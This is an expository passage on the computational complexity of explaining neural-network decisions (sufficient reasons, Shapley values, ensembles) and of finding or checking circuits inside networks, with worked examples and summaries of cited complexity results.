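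A real computer cannot store an unlimited queue, so the finiteness reply also applies to agents. An agent with one terabyte of storage has at most 2^(8 × 10^12) states, a number with about 2.4 trillion digits. If nothing outside the computer affects the agent, questions about all its possible runs are decidable. If the agent can use the internet or store data on other computers, the count must also include the states of those outside systems.

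## How hard is it to check which input features explain a decision?

Trying every combination of values for the other features shows whether a given set of features fixes the output of a multilayer perceptron with yes-or-no inputs. But unless P equals NP, no algorithm can settle this in polynomial time for every such network, and finding the smallest set of features that fixes the output is probably even harder. The problem is easier for simpler models. It is also easier for explanations that allow exceptions or cover only a listed set of inputs, but those explanations guarantee less.

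### From a formula to a network

The hardness proof uses the translation from logical formulas to networks described earlier. Take the formula

(x1 or x2) and (not x1 or x3) and (not x2 or x3).

Each bracket is a clause, which is true if at least one of its parts is true. If s is the sum of the parts, 1 − ReLU(1 − s) is 0 when every part is 0, and 1 otherwise. Writing "not x" as 1 − x gives three clause values:

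- c1 = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)
- c2 = 1 − ReLU(x1 − x3)
- c3 = 1 − ReLU(x2 − x3)

For m clauses, ReLU(c1 + … + cm − (m − 1)) is 1 if all of them are true and 0 otherwise. The network for this formula is therefore ReLU(c1 + c2 + c3 − 2).

On the input (0, 0, 0), c1 is 0 and the other two are 1, so the output is 0. Suppose someone claims that no feature matters to this output, meaning that the empty set is a sufficient reason for it. The claim is false, because the network outputs 1 on (1, 0, 1). Now add a fourth clause, "not x3", and change the last unit to ReLU(c1 + c2 + c3 + c4 − 3). The output on (0, 0, 0) is still 0, but the claim is now true because no input satisfies all four clauses. The fourth clause requires x3 = 0, the second and third then require x1 = 0 and x2 = 0, and these values make the first clause false.

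A neural network can compute any Boolean formula. If the network outputs 1 on the chosen input, that input satisfies the formula. If it outputs 0, the claim that no feature matters to this output is true exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula. A fast checker for sufficient reasons would therefore also decide satisfiability quickly, so checking them is coNP-hard, and it is coNP-complete because the problem is also in coNP. Barceló and colleagues prove the same result using tautologies, which are formulas that every assignment makes true.

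The problem is hard even for shallow networks with small weights. The network has one hidden layer with a unit for each clause, and all its weights are 1 or −1. SAT is NP-complete even with three variables per clause, so each hidden unit needs only three input features.

### Three questions about a decision

Most later work on the complexity of explanations builds on the framework of Barceló and colleagues. They compared three types of model on three questions, which the imaginary journal editor could answer about a rejected paper:

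- What is the smallest change that would flip the output? The editor might reply that a better motivation and two fewer formulas would have been enough. Such an explanation is often called a counterfactual.
- What is the smallest sufficient reason? This is the kind of answer the editor gave about page count and font size.
- If some features stay fixed, how many completions get a given output? The editor might reply that the journal accepts only 1 in 20 papers that do not cite it.

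The three types of model are free binary decision diagrams, perceptrons, and multilayer perceptrons with ReLU units. A free binary decision diagram is a flow chart that tests one feature at each step and never tests the same feature twice on any route. Decision trees are a special case. A perceptron is a single unit that outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias is at least 0.

| Question | Decision diagram | Perceptron | Multilayer perceptron |
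|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Check a sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

An algorithm can check a sufficient reason in a decision diagram by deleting every branch that contradicts the fixed features. The reason is valid if all the end points still reachable from the root have the same label.

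For a perceptron, an algorithm can rank the features by how much fixing each one protects the output. Suppose the weights are 3, −5 and −2 and the bias is 0. On (1, 0, 1) the sum is 1, so the output is 1. If all features are free, the sum can fall as low as −7. Fixing x2 = 0 raises this minimum to −2, and also fixing x1 = 1 raises it to 1. These two features are a sufficient reason because the output stays 1 whatever the value of x3. No single feature is enough, because fixing x2 raises the minimum the most and still leaves it below 0.

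Counting completions is harder for a perceptron because it amounts to counting the subsets of a list of numbers whose sums stay below a limit. This is difficult only if the numbers are very large. With whole-number weights, an algorithm can go through the features one by one and keep a count of the ways to reach each sum. For 784 weights between −255 and 255, this takes at most about 157 million additions. Small weights do not help with multilayer perceptrons, since the clause networks already use only 1 and −1.

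### Why finding a small reason is harder than checking one

A sufficient reason for a decision is a set of input features whose values guarantee the same output, whatever values the other features take. In a decision tree, checking whether a given set is a sufficient reason takes time proportional to the size of the tree, but finding the smallest one among exponentially many sets is NP-complete. In a multilayer perceptron, checking even one set is coNP-complete. Deciding whether a sufficient reason with k features exists combines the search for a set with a check over all values of the other features, and this "there exists, for all" form is characteristic of Σ₂ᵖ.

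To prove that the problem is hard for that class, Barceló and colleagues start from a question about formulas. If a list of conditions, such as "x1, x3 and x5 are true", makes a formula true, are some k of those conditions enough? Translating the formula directly into a network fails because a small sufficient reason might use features outside the list. The proof therefore joins k + 1 copies of the formula with "and". The copies share the listed variables, but each has its own version of every other variable. If a reason fixes only k features, at least one copy has none of its own variables fixed, so the listed variables that the reason fixes must be enough to make that copy true.

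Finding an irreducible reason is easier. Such a reason stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. An algorithm can start with all n features and try dropping each one in turn, keeping it only if the remaining features are not sufficient without it. This takes n checks, although each check is coNP-complete. The result depends on the order in which the algorithm tries the features. For a network that computes "x1 or (x2 and x3)", on the input (1, 1, 1), trying to drop x1 first leaves x2 and x3. That reason is irreducible, but x1 alone would have been enough.

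A decision may also have a huge number of equally small sufficient reasons. For example, a network might output 1 when at least 10 of its 20 inputs are 1. If all 20 are 1, any 10 of them are enough to guarantee that output, so the decision has 184,756 smallest sufficient reasons. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) prove in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* that this number can grow in proportion to 2^n/√n, where n is the number of input features.

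Similar questions about a single feature can differ greatly in difficulty. A feature belongs to every sufficient reason exactly when changing it alone flips the output, which takes one extra run of the network to test. By contrast, deciding whether a feature belongs to no irreducible reason is complete for Π₂ᵖ, the class of complements of Σ₂ᵖ problems.

### Reasons that allow exceptions

A strict sufficient reason fails if a single completion changes the output, even if the other 2^700 do not. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) study a weaker requirement, that the output stay the same with probability at least δ when the chosen features are fixed and the others are set at random.

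Exact answers are harder to compute under this definition. Deciding whether a given set reaches δ is hard for PP, a class of questions of the form "do more than half of all y pass an easy test?" When 1/2 ≤ δ < 1, deciding whether some set of at most k features reaches δ is complete for NP^PP, which combines a search over sets with a PP question about each one. NP^PP contains Σ₂ᵖ.

Approximate checking is much easier. Suppose a checker only has to distinguish sets that reach δ from sets that fall short of it by more than 0.1. The bound that Wäldchen and colleagues use shows that 220 random completions are enough for the checker to be right with probability at least 2/3, and about 2,800 reduce the chance of error to one in a million. Neither number depends on how many features there are. But sampling cannot show that a reason has no exceptions.

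The smallest set is hard to find even with sampling. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set much closer in size to the smallest than the set of all features. They build a function that outputs 1 when its input either satisfies a formula or has a long block of extra features all equal to 1. If the formula is satisfiable, fixing a few features makes an output of 1 very likely. Otherwise, one has to fix nearly the whole block, which can be as long as the proof requires.

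Allowing exceptions also breaks the method of dropping features one at a time. Take a network that outputs 0 when exactly two of its three inputs are 1, and outputs 1 otherwise. The output on (1, 1, 1) is 1, and the table shows how likely it is to stay at 1.

| Features fixed at 1 | Probability that the output is 1 |
|---|---|
| All three | 1 |
| Any two | 1/2 |
| Any one | 1/2 |
| None | 5/8 |

If δ is 0.6, dropping any one feature makes the set insufficient, so the method stops with all three, even though the empty set would have been sufficient.

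### Shapley values

Many tools give each feature a score instead of choosing a set. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, is a common choice. Let v(S) be the average output when the features in S keep their values and the others vary at random. The Shapley value of feature i among n features is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)!/n! × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)),

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. This is the average change in v when one fixes feature i, over all orders in which one could fix the features.

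The earlier network, which outputs 1 when x1 and x2 are both 1, has an average output of 1/4. On the input (1, 1, 0), fixing x1 before x2 raises the average from 1/4 to 1/2, and fixing x1 after x2 raises it from 1/2 to 1. The Shapley value of x1 is therefore (1/4 + 1/2)/2 = 3/8. x2 also gets 3/8 by symmetry, and x3 gets 0.

The Shapley values add up to 3/4, the output on this input minus the average output. The same relation holds for every network, so computing all the Shapley values also gives the average output, and hence the number of inputs on which the network outputs 1. For a clause network, that is the number of assignments that satisfy the formula. Computing Shapley values for multilayer perceptrons is therefore #P-hard.

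Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, credit Van den Broeck and colleagues with linking Shapley values to counting. If the features are independent, computing Shapley values takes polynomial time for a single decision tree but is #P-complete for a linear classifier (a perceptron).

The difficulty for linear classifiers comes from the threshold. If the output is the weighted sum itself, the Shapley value of xᵢ is its weight times the difference between xᵢ and its average. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) proves a similar contrast for a larger class of models. A credit score can therefore be easy to explain even when the resulting yes-or-no decision is hard to explain.

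### One decision or every decision

Bassan, Amir and Katz also ask which sets of features determine the output on every input. They call such a set a global sufficient reason. For the network that outputs 1 only when x1 and x2 are both 1, the smallest such set is {x1, x2}, although x1 = 0 alone explains the output on (0, 0, 0).

There is only one irreducible global sufficient reason. Suppose S and T are both global sufficient reasons, and two inputs x and z agree on every feature that S and T share. Some input y then agrees with x on S and with z on T. Because S and T are each sufficient, y has the same output as x and the same output as z, so the shared features are sufficient by themselves. The irreducible set consists of every feature that affects the output on at least one input. An algorithm can therefore test each feature separately, without searching through combinations.

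| Smallest sufficient reason for | Decision tree | Perceptron | Multilayer perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Every decision | P | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

Explaining every decision is easier than explaining one for trees and multilayer perceptrons, but harder for perceptrons. For example, a perceptron with four yes-or-no inputs outputs 1 if 14x1 + 21x2 + 35x3 + x4 is at least 50. Here x4 can matter only if the other terms add up to exactly 49, which they do when x1 and x3 are 1 and x2 is 0. If the threshold is 51, the other terms would have to add up to 50, which is impossible because their weights are all multiples of 7. So x4 never matters, even though its weight is not 0. With arbitrary weights, finding out whether a feature matters means solving the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete.

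A single set of features that explains every decision may be easier to find than a set that explains one decision, but it is often less informative. It can leave out a feature only if that feature never affects any output, so for a trained network it may include nearly all the features.

### Only realistic inputs

If someone fixes 50 pixels in an image of a handwritten digit and fills in the rest at random, the result is usually noise. A strict sufficient reason must hold however the remaining pixels are filled in, so it can fail because of an image that nobody would submit. In *Hard to Explain*, Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) study a remedy in which a second model detects realistic inputs. The reason then has to hold only for completed images that this model accepts as realistic.

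Smaller reasons may now be enough, but checking them is at least as hard as explaining the detector. Given any network g and input x, let the classifier output 1 on x and 0 on everything else, which a small decision tree can do. Let the detector accept exactly the inputs on which g's output differs from its output on x. The classifier's output changes on every input except x, so a set of features is a sufficient reason only if the detector accepts none of its completions. That happens exactly when the set is a sufficient reason for g.

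Pairing a decision tree with a neural network as its detector moves the problem of finding the smallest change from P to NP-complete, and the problem of counting completions from P to #P-complete. Finding the smallest change is NP-complete even when the classifier and detector are both perceptrons. If both are decision trees, attaching a copy of one to every leaf of the other gives a single tree of polynomial size. In all these cases, the explanation can be no more reliable than the detector.

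What counts as realistic also matters for Shapley values. Amir and colleagues report that Van den Broeck and colleagues found that the complexity differs between fully independent features and a naive Bayes distribution, in which the features are independent only once the class is known.

### Ensembles and additive models

Many systems combine the votes of simple models, as a random forest does with decision trees. The clause construction shows why such ensembles are hard to explain. A tree with four end points can represent a clause with three variables. An ensemble for m clauses has one tree per clause and m − 1 trees that always vote no, so the majority votes yes only if every clause is true. Checking a sufficient reason is therefore coNP-complete even if every tree is this small.

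Limiting the number of trees helps more than limiting their size. Every input leads to one end point in each tree, so a checker can go through all combinations of end points and ignore any whose end points contradict each other. Three trees with 1,000 end points each have a billion combinations, while 100 trees with eight end points each have about 2 × 10^90. In their study of ensembles, Bassan and colleagues prove that, for any fixed number of trees, an algorithm can check sufficient reasons, find smallest changes, count completions and compute Shapley values in polynomial time. Finding the smallest sufficient reason remains NP-hard because it is already NP-hard for one tree.

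Combining two linear classifiers is enough to make checking hard. One can require a weighted sum to be at least T and the other can require it to be at most T. Both accept only if the sum is exactly T, so deciding whether any input satisfies both is again the subset-sum problem. Combining neural networks doesn't change the complexity class, because several networks and a vote can be rewritten as one larger network.

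Additive models are easier to explain because each feature contributes separately to the score. The score is β₀ + β₁f₁(x₁) + … + βₙfₙ(xₙ), where each component fᵢ depends on a single feature. To find the smallest change or the smallest sufficient reason, an algorithm needs only the highest and lowest values of each component. For 784 features with 256 possible values each, finding these takes about 200,000 component evaluations, even if every component is a neural network.

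Bassan and colleagues show that, for additive models, this advantage depends on being able to list a feature's possible values. If a feature can be any real number in a range, the output of a neural network with one input can rise and fall exponentially many times, which makes its maximum hard to find. The advantage remains for splines, which are curves made of simple polynomial pieces.

Checking whether a feature ever affects the output can be easier with real-valued inputs than with binary ones. In the perceptron with threshold 51, x4 has no effect if the inputs are 0 or 1. If they can be any numbers between 0 and 1, the first three terms can add up to 50.5, and x4 then changes the output.

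For additive models, Bassan and colleagues suggest dividing continuous inputs into a few ranges and rounding the weights. With rounded weights, an algorithm can count completions using a table of sums, as it can for the perceptron. As with other forms of quantisation, the guarantee then applies only to the modified model. These measures also do not solve the problem for ordinary multilayer perceptrons, since the clause networks already have two values per feature and weights of 1 and −1.

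### Explanations over a data set

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) gives a polynomial-time method for any model that can be run in polynomial time, including a neural network. The method considers only the inputs in a chosen finite data set. Given a set of features S, it takes each input x in the data and computes what share of the inputs that match x on S get the same output as x. The average of these shares must be at least δ.

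An algorithm can compute this average for any S by running the network once on every input, storing the outputs and comparing the stored inputs. Dropping features one at a time now leads to an irreducible set, because fixing another feature never lowers the average, although it can lower the probability for a single input. For example, take the network that outputs 0 when exactly two of its three features are 1, and suppose the data consist of its eight possible inputs. Fixing one feature lowers the probability for (1, 1, 1) from 0.625 to 0.5, but raises the average over all eight inputs from about 0.53 to 0.56.

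For a single decision, finding an irreducible set of features remains NP-hard for neural networks, even with a finite data set. For the average, the irreducible set is no longer unique when δ is below 1, and considering features in different orders can give sets of different sizes. If the features are also independent, adding them one at a time gives a set whose size is within a bounded factor of the smallest possible. For sets of features that flip outputs when changed, that factor grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs in the data.

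The method works for any network because the claim concerns only a listed set of inputs. But a high score can be meaningless. If each patient in a table has a unique record number, no other patient matches on it, so the record number alone scores a perfect 1, whatever the network does. Similarly, two photographs rarely agree exactly on a few dozen pixels, so almost any few dozen pixels may seem to explain every output.

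### Does complexity measure interpretability?

Barceló and colleagues call one type of model more "c-interpretable" than another for a given question if answering that question for the first type is in a strictly lower complexity class. Their results partly agree with the common view that decision trees and linear models are easier to interpret than neural networks. They also compare shallow and deep networks using a finer theory of complexity. Assuming that a certain hierarchy of classes is strict, they show that for networks with limited weights, finding the smallest input change that alters the decision is easier with 6 layers than with 36, but their theorem doesn't establish a difference between 6 layers and 12.

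But the ranking depends on the question. Finding the smallest sufficient reason for a decision is easier for perceptrons than for decision trees, while counting completions is harder. The ranking can also depend on notation, as it did for limits on text length. Counting completions for a perceptron is #P-complete if the weights are written in ordinary notation but takes polynomial time if they are written in tally marks, even though tally marks don't make the model easier for a person to understand.

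Complexity classes also don't account for the size of any particular model. A decision tree with a million end points belongs to an "easy" class, even though nobody could understand the whole tree. Networks belong to a "hard" class, but if a network has only ten yes-or-no inputs, 1,024 runs are enough to see its output for every possible input.

None of these theorems measures how well people understand an explanation. Barceló and colleagues say they are comparing a formal notion with popular opinion, not defining interpretability. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues cite studies in which sufficient reasons and counterfactuals helped people predict a model's outputs better than feature scores did. These studies are evidence about which kinds of explanation are useful, but they do not show that explanations are less useful when they take longer to compute.

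The complexity results are better understood as measuring the worst-case difficulty of guaranteeing that an explanation is correct. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that income and missed payments alone decided a loan application. The applicant can understand this equally well whether the bank used a decision tree or a neural network. An auditor can check the claim for a decision tree in time proportional to the size of the tree. The check may also be fast for some neural networks, but no known method is fast for all of them.

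## How hard is it to find or check a circuit inside a network?

Running a circuit and the whole network on one input and comparing their outputs is enough to check whether they agree on that input. Finding a small circuit that passes this check is NP-complete, and finding a small one that agrees with the network on every input is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, prove these results for multilayer perceptrons and study most of the other kinds of circuit that researchers look for. They also define a weaker kind of circuit that an algorithm can find quickly, and argue that existing tools are well suited to finding it.

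### Kinds of circuit

Researchers look for circuits because a network may use only a small fraction of its components for each of its abilities. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) follows a common procedure. It ranks a language model's neurons (units) by how strongly each affects the probability of a particular token, then adds neurons to a circuit until the circuit passes two tests. The probability should stay close to its original value when every neuron outside the circuit is set to 0, and it should fall sharply when the circuit's own neurons are set to 0. A circuit of 11 neurons kept 95% of the original probability, and the model without those 11 kept 20%.

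To turn such aims into precise questions, Adolfi and colleagues define a circuit as a subset of a network's units together with all the connections between them. Removing a unit means setting its output to 0, which researchers call zero ablation. A sufficient circuit keeps the network's input and output units. The final answer is 1 if the output unit's sum is above 0, and 0 otherwise.

For example, suppose a network has one input and three hidden units, a, b and c, which each copy the input. It outputs 1 if a + b + c − 1 is above 0, which happens when at least two hidden units are active. The examples in the table are for the input 1 and list only hidden units.

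| Query | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit | It gives the network's output without the other units | a and b |
| Minimal sufficient circuit | It is sufficient, and no smaller circuit inside it is | a and b, but not all three |
| Necessary circuit | It shares at least one unit with every sufficient circuit | a and b, because every two hidden units include one of them |
| Ablation | Removing these units changes the output | a and b |
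| Clamping | Fixing these units at a chosen value changes the output | a and b, fixed at 0 |
| Patched circuit | Giving these units the values they have on another input produces that input's output | a and b, with their values from the input 0 |
| Robustness | Removing any k units from a chosen set leaves the output unchanged | a, b and c, for k = 1 |

Adolfi and colleagues sometimes describe a necessary circuit as the units that all sufficient circuits share. In this network, no hidden unit belongs to all of them, but a and b still meet the formal definition. The definition is useful only for hidden units, because the output unit belongs to every sufficient circuit and is always a trivial answer.

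### Checking a given circuit

Checking a circuit on 10,000 listed inputs takes 10,000 runs of the circuit and 10,000 of the network. Checking it on every possible input is coNP-complete, even if the circuit leaves out only one unit.

The clause networks from the previous section show why. For each clause, let a hidden unit hᵢ output 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Add a unit g that always outputs 1, and let the network output 1 if g − h₁ − … − hₘ is above 0 and 0 otherwise. The network then outputs 1 exactly when all m clauses are true. Without g, the sum is never above 0, so the remaining circuit always outputs 0. It agrees with the network on every input exactly when no input satisfies all the clauses. A fast way to check whether a single unit can be removed without changing the output would therefore also be a fast way to decide satisfiability.

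### Why small circuits are hard to find

Running a circuit on one input is enough to check that it works on that input, so finding a small one is in NP. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the problem is also NP-hard by reducing the clique problem to it. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them, and a clique is a group of points with a line between every two. Deciding whether a graph has a clique of k points is NP-complete.

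A clique of k points has k(k − 1)/2 lines. If the graph has fewer lines than that, it has no such clique. Otherwise, the proof translates the graph into a network with four layers:

1. The input unit receives the value 1.
2. Each point has a unit that copies the input.
3. Each line has a unit that outputs 1 if the units for both its end points output 1, and 0 otherwise.
4. The output unit gives 1 if at least k(k − 1)/2 line units output 1.

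The full network outputs 1, and the problem is to decide whether some circuit of at most k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 units does too. Such a circuit must include the input unit, the output unit and at least k(k − 1)/2 line units, so it can include at most k point units. A line unit works only if the circuit includes both of its end points. The circuit therefore outputs 1 only if it includes k points with a line between every two of them, which is a clique. Conversely, any clique of k points gives a circuit within the size limit that outputs 1.

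Suppose k is 3, so the limit is 8 units, and take two graphs with four points and four lines each. Both give networks that have 10 units and output 1. In the first graph, three lines form a triangle and the fourth connects it to the remaining point. The triangle gives a sufficient circuit with 3 line units, 3 point units, the input and the output, for a total of 8. In the second graph, the lines form a square. Any three sides of a square touch all four corners, so the smallest sufficient circuit has 9 units, which is over the limit.

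### Agreement on every input

Finding a small circuit that agrees with the network on all inputs has the same "there exists, for all" form as finding a small sufficient reason, so it is also in Σ₂ᵖ. The hardness proof uses formulas that are always true and consist of terms joined by "or". The problem is to decide whether some k of the terms are enough to keep it always true. In "x, or not x, or (y and z)", for instance, the first two terms are enough.

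Adolfi and colleagues build a network with two units for each term and one unit for each condition, such as "x" or "not x". An extra unit makes the circuit fail on some input if any condition unit is missing. The circuit can therefore be made smaller only by dropping terms, and it agrees with the network on every input exactly when the formula made of the remaining terms is still always true.

An algorithm can translate the problem for one input into a SAT formula in polynomial time, and SAT solvers often work well in practice. No such translation exists for the problem over all inputs unless NP equals Σ₂ᵖ.

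The table gives the complexity of the main queries. The first five rows ask for at most k units.

| Query | One input | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Minimal sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Necessary circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Ablation or clamping | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Patched circuit | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Robustness | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
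| Count sufficient circuits of at most k units | #P-complete | #P-hard |

Adolfi and colleagues prove that checking robustness over all inputs is coNP-hard and place the problem in the larger class Π₂ᵖ. The problem is also in coNP, because one set of units and one input on which removing those units changes the output are enough to refute a claim of robustness.

Some questions about circuits are easy to answer, such as which units respond to a particular concept. Adolfi and colleagues call these units gnostic neurons. Running the network once on each of 1,000 pictures with dogs and 1,000 without shows which units exceed a chosen threshold on all the dog pictures and none of the others. Their paper leaves open the complexity of the version that covers all inputs.

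### Shallow networks and small circuits

The search may be slow only for deep networks or large circuits. Researchers can test this using parameterised complexity theory. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm solves it in time f(k) × n^c, where n is the size of the problem, k is a quantity that may stay small in practice, f is any computable function and c is a constant. Trying every set of 10 units in a network of 1,000 means testing about 2.6 × 10^23 sets. With k = 10 and n = 1,000, an algorithm that took 2^k × n steps would need about a million.

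If FPT ≠ W[1], the clique proof rules out fixed-parameter tractable algorithms for finding small circuits in shallow networks. The network in the proof always has four layers, one input unit, one output unit and weights of 0 or 1, and the size of the circuit depends only on k. So if finding these circuits were fixed-parameter tractable, finding cliques would be too. Finding cliques is at least as hard as every problem in the class W[1], and most complexity theorists believe that some of those problems are not fixed-parameter tractable. This assumption, FPT ≠ W[1], implies that P ≠ NP, so it is also unproven.

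Limiting depth and width together makes the problem fixed-parameter tractable, but only because it limits the size of the whole network. Limiting robustness checks to a small part of the network is more useful. If a claim is about removing units from a chosen set of 20, there are about a million subsets to try on a given input, however large the rest of the network is.

For larger regions, one can search for damaging removals without trying every removal. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split a network's weights into simple subcomponents. Their training method aims to preserve the network's behaviour when many subcomponents are removed, even if an adversary picks them to do as much damage as possible. This is a practical counterpart of the robustness query. If the adversary finds no damaging set, that is evidence of robustness, but not proof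 unless the search covers every set.

### Approximate answers

A researcher might accept a circuit that is slightly larger than necessary, but for ablation, even a rough approximation is hard to guarantee. Adolfi and colleagues prove this using dominating sets, which are sets of points in a graph such that every other point is connected to at least one of them. They turn any graph into a network in which the smallest set of units whose removal changes the output has exactly as many members as the graph's smallest dominating set. Unless FPT = W[1], no polynomial-time algorithm always finds a dominating set within a constant factor of the smallest, whether that factor is 2 or 1,000, so no such algorithm exists for ablation either.

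The result for sufficient circuits is weaker. Unless P equals NP, there is some percentage for which no polynomial-time algorithm always finds a circuit within that percentage of the smallest size. This leaves open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can always find a circuit at most twice as large as necessary. The proof also requires every unit in the circuit to receive input from another unit in the circuit. Without that requirement, one could remove nearly all the units in two layers of the network built for the proof without changing its output.

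Adolfi and colleagues also sketch a proof that randomness does not help with the hard queries. It covers three kinds of polynomial-time method:

- methods that give a wrong answer in only a small number of cases;
- methods that give the right answer with high probability on every network;
- methods that are always right and usually fast.

The sketch relies on several standard conjectures about complexity classes. Among methods that sometimes make mistakes, results of this kind rule out only those that fail on a vanishing share of all possible networks, so a method that fails on 1% of them could still exist.

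An earlier study by the same three researchers, *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (2024), uses similar arguments against a belief it calls folklore in the cognitive sciences. The belief is that artificial networks offer a shortcut to theories of the mind because researchers can observe and alter every part of them. The study proves that basic circuit-finding questions are infeasible to answer even approximately. Full access to a network makes each experiment easy, but there may be too many to run.

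### A circuit with one known breaking point

Because minimal circuits are hard to find, Adolfi and colleagues propose looking for quasi-minimal ones. A quasi-minimal sufficient circuit gives the right output on a chosen input and contains a unit, called a breaking point, whose removal changes that output. Every unit in a minimal circuit is a breaking point, but a quasi-minimal circuit needs only one, so many of its other units may be superfluous.

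The algorithm works as follows:

1. Put the network's units in any order, for example with those that seem least important first.
2. Note that the network gives the right output with no units removed, and fails with all of them removed because there is then no output.
3. Find the point halfway between the last known success and the first known failure, and test the network with all the units before that point removed.
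4. Record the result as the new success or the new failure, and repeat until the two differ by a single unit.

Suppose there are eight units. Removing the first four leaves the output unchanged, removing the first six changes it, and removing the first five leaves it unchanged. The circuit then consists of units 6, 7 and 8, and unit 6 is the breaking point. Each test halves the remaining range, so a million units need about 20 tests.

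The method works even if removing more units sometimes repairs the output, because any sequence that starts with a success and ends with a failure contains a success immediately followed by a failure, and the method only has to find one such pair. However, the circuit it finds depends on the order of the units and may include nearly the whole network. A similar algorithm finds quasi-minimal patched circuits by gradually patching units instead of removing them.

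### What automated circuit discovery finds

Adolfi and colleagues apply this idea to a well-known automated circuit discovery tool that Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023. The tool goes through a network's components one at a time and removes each one if doing so has little effect on the behaviour under study. It runs in polynomial time, so it cannot always find the smallest sufficient circuit unless P equals NP. Adolfi and colleagues argue that it produces interesting results because it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits.

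Removing units one at a time can guarantee more than one breaking point. Suppose an algorithm removes single units as long as the output on a given input stays the same, and rechecks all the remaining units after each removal. With n units, it runs the network at most about n² times. When it stops, every remaining unit is a breaking point, though the circuit may still not be minimal.

For example, let p, q and r each copy the input 1. Two more units compute u = ReLU(2p + 2q − 2) and v = ReLU(3r − p − q), and the network outputs 1 if u + v − 2 is above 0.

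| Hidden units kept | u | v | u + v − 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All except p, or all except q | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All except r | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All except u | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| All except v | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only r and v | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Removing any single unit changes the output, so the algorithm stops with all five, even though r and v alone are enough. This can happen because adding a unit to a circuit can change its output. It cannot happen with strict sufficient reasons, because fixing another input feature never makes a sufficient set insufficient.

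The example also shows why minimality is hard to check. Adolfi and colleagues classify the search for a minimal circuit of bounded size on one input as NP-complete. That classification requires a quick way to verify that a proposed circuit is minimal, which they do not give, and testing the units individually is not enough. They leave open how hard it is to find a minimal circuit of any size.

### Circuits that fail on new inputs

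In experiments, some simplified versions of networks have matched the original on test data but not on other inputs. Researchers call these cases interpretability illusions. Adolfi and colleagues think the gap between NP and Σ₂ᵖ partly explains them. Methods that search for quasi-minimal circuits check a limited set of inputs, so they cannot ensure that a circuit matches the network on all inputs.

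An illusion can arise even without computational hardness. Take a network that outputs 1 if x1 or x2 is 1, with one hidden unit for each input. If x2 is 0 in all the test data, the hidden unit for x1 reproduces every output in that data by itself, but it fails on the input (0, 1). Someone with unlimited computing power would choose the same circuit, because it is the smallest one that fits the data. The complexity results explain why the obvious remedy, searching for circuits that work on every input, can require so much computation.

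*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) measured a similar gap for inputs instead of internal units. The task was to find the fewest blocks of an image that determine the decisions of a fixed digit classifier. Each image had 16 blocks with four possible values each. Eleven blocks were enough for 510 held-out images, but 15 were needed for all 4^16 (about 4.3 billion) possible images. For each of the four extra blocks, Simas gives two images that receive different labels even though they differ only in blocks outside the smaller set. The classifier's decision-tree structure let Simas establish the 15-block result without running the classifier on every image.

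Adolfi and colleagues did not test trained networks. They acknowledge that trained networks might have a structure that makes good circuits easy to find, but interpret the existing experiments as evidence against this. One such structure is redundancy. If many circuits produce the same behaviour, a search is more likely to find one of them, but there are then many competing explanations of that behaviour.

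### Other kinds of ablation and tolerance

Several of the queries use zero ablation, which many researchers criticise. If a unit's output is always close to 5, setting it to 0 may put the network in a state that no real input produces. Patching avoids this by using values from another input, but finding a small patched circuit for a given pair of inputs is still NP-complete, so the hardness does not come only from zero ablation.

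The proofs also require the circuit and the network to give exactly the same output, whereas the circuit in *Sparse Transformer* kept 95% of a probability. Adolfi and colleagues suggest approximate outputs as a topic for future work. Allowing a small error on each input would not remove the worst-case hardness, because when the only possible outputs are 0 and 1, any error smaller than 1 must be 0, and the clique proof still applies. If the circuit is instead allowed to be wrong on a small share of inputs, sampling can test whether a given circuit meets that standard.

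### Transformers and causal abstraction

Adolfi and colleagues conclude that their results bear on searches for circuits of individual neurons in transformers, because transformers contain multilayer perceptrons. But many searches use larger parts. *Query Circuits* (2025) explains that the components are usually whole attention heads and whole perceptrons, and that a circuit is a set of connections between them. The hardness proofs don't directly cover searches for circuits of this kind.

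The number of possible circuits is still enormous. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) counts 3h + 2 direct connections in a first block with h attention heads, which is 38 for 12 heads, and the number of indirect connections grows with the square of the depth. The method learns which connections to keep, aiming for the smallest set that works. A search with many candidates isn't necessarily hard, though. The halving algorithm quickly finds a quasi-minimal circuit among exponentially many candidates.

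*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a circuit-finding method for neurons that needs computation roughly proportional to the square of the number of locations it examines in the model. Because this growth is polynomial, the method cannot find the smallest sufficient circuit in every network unless P equals NP, but it may still find useful circuits in trained models.

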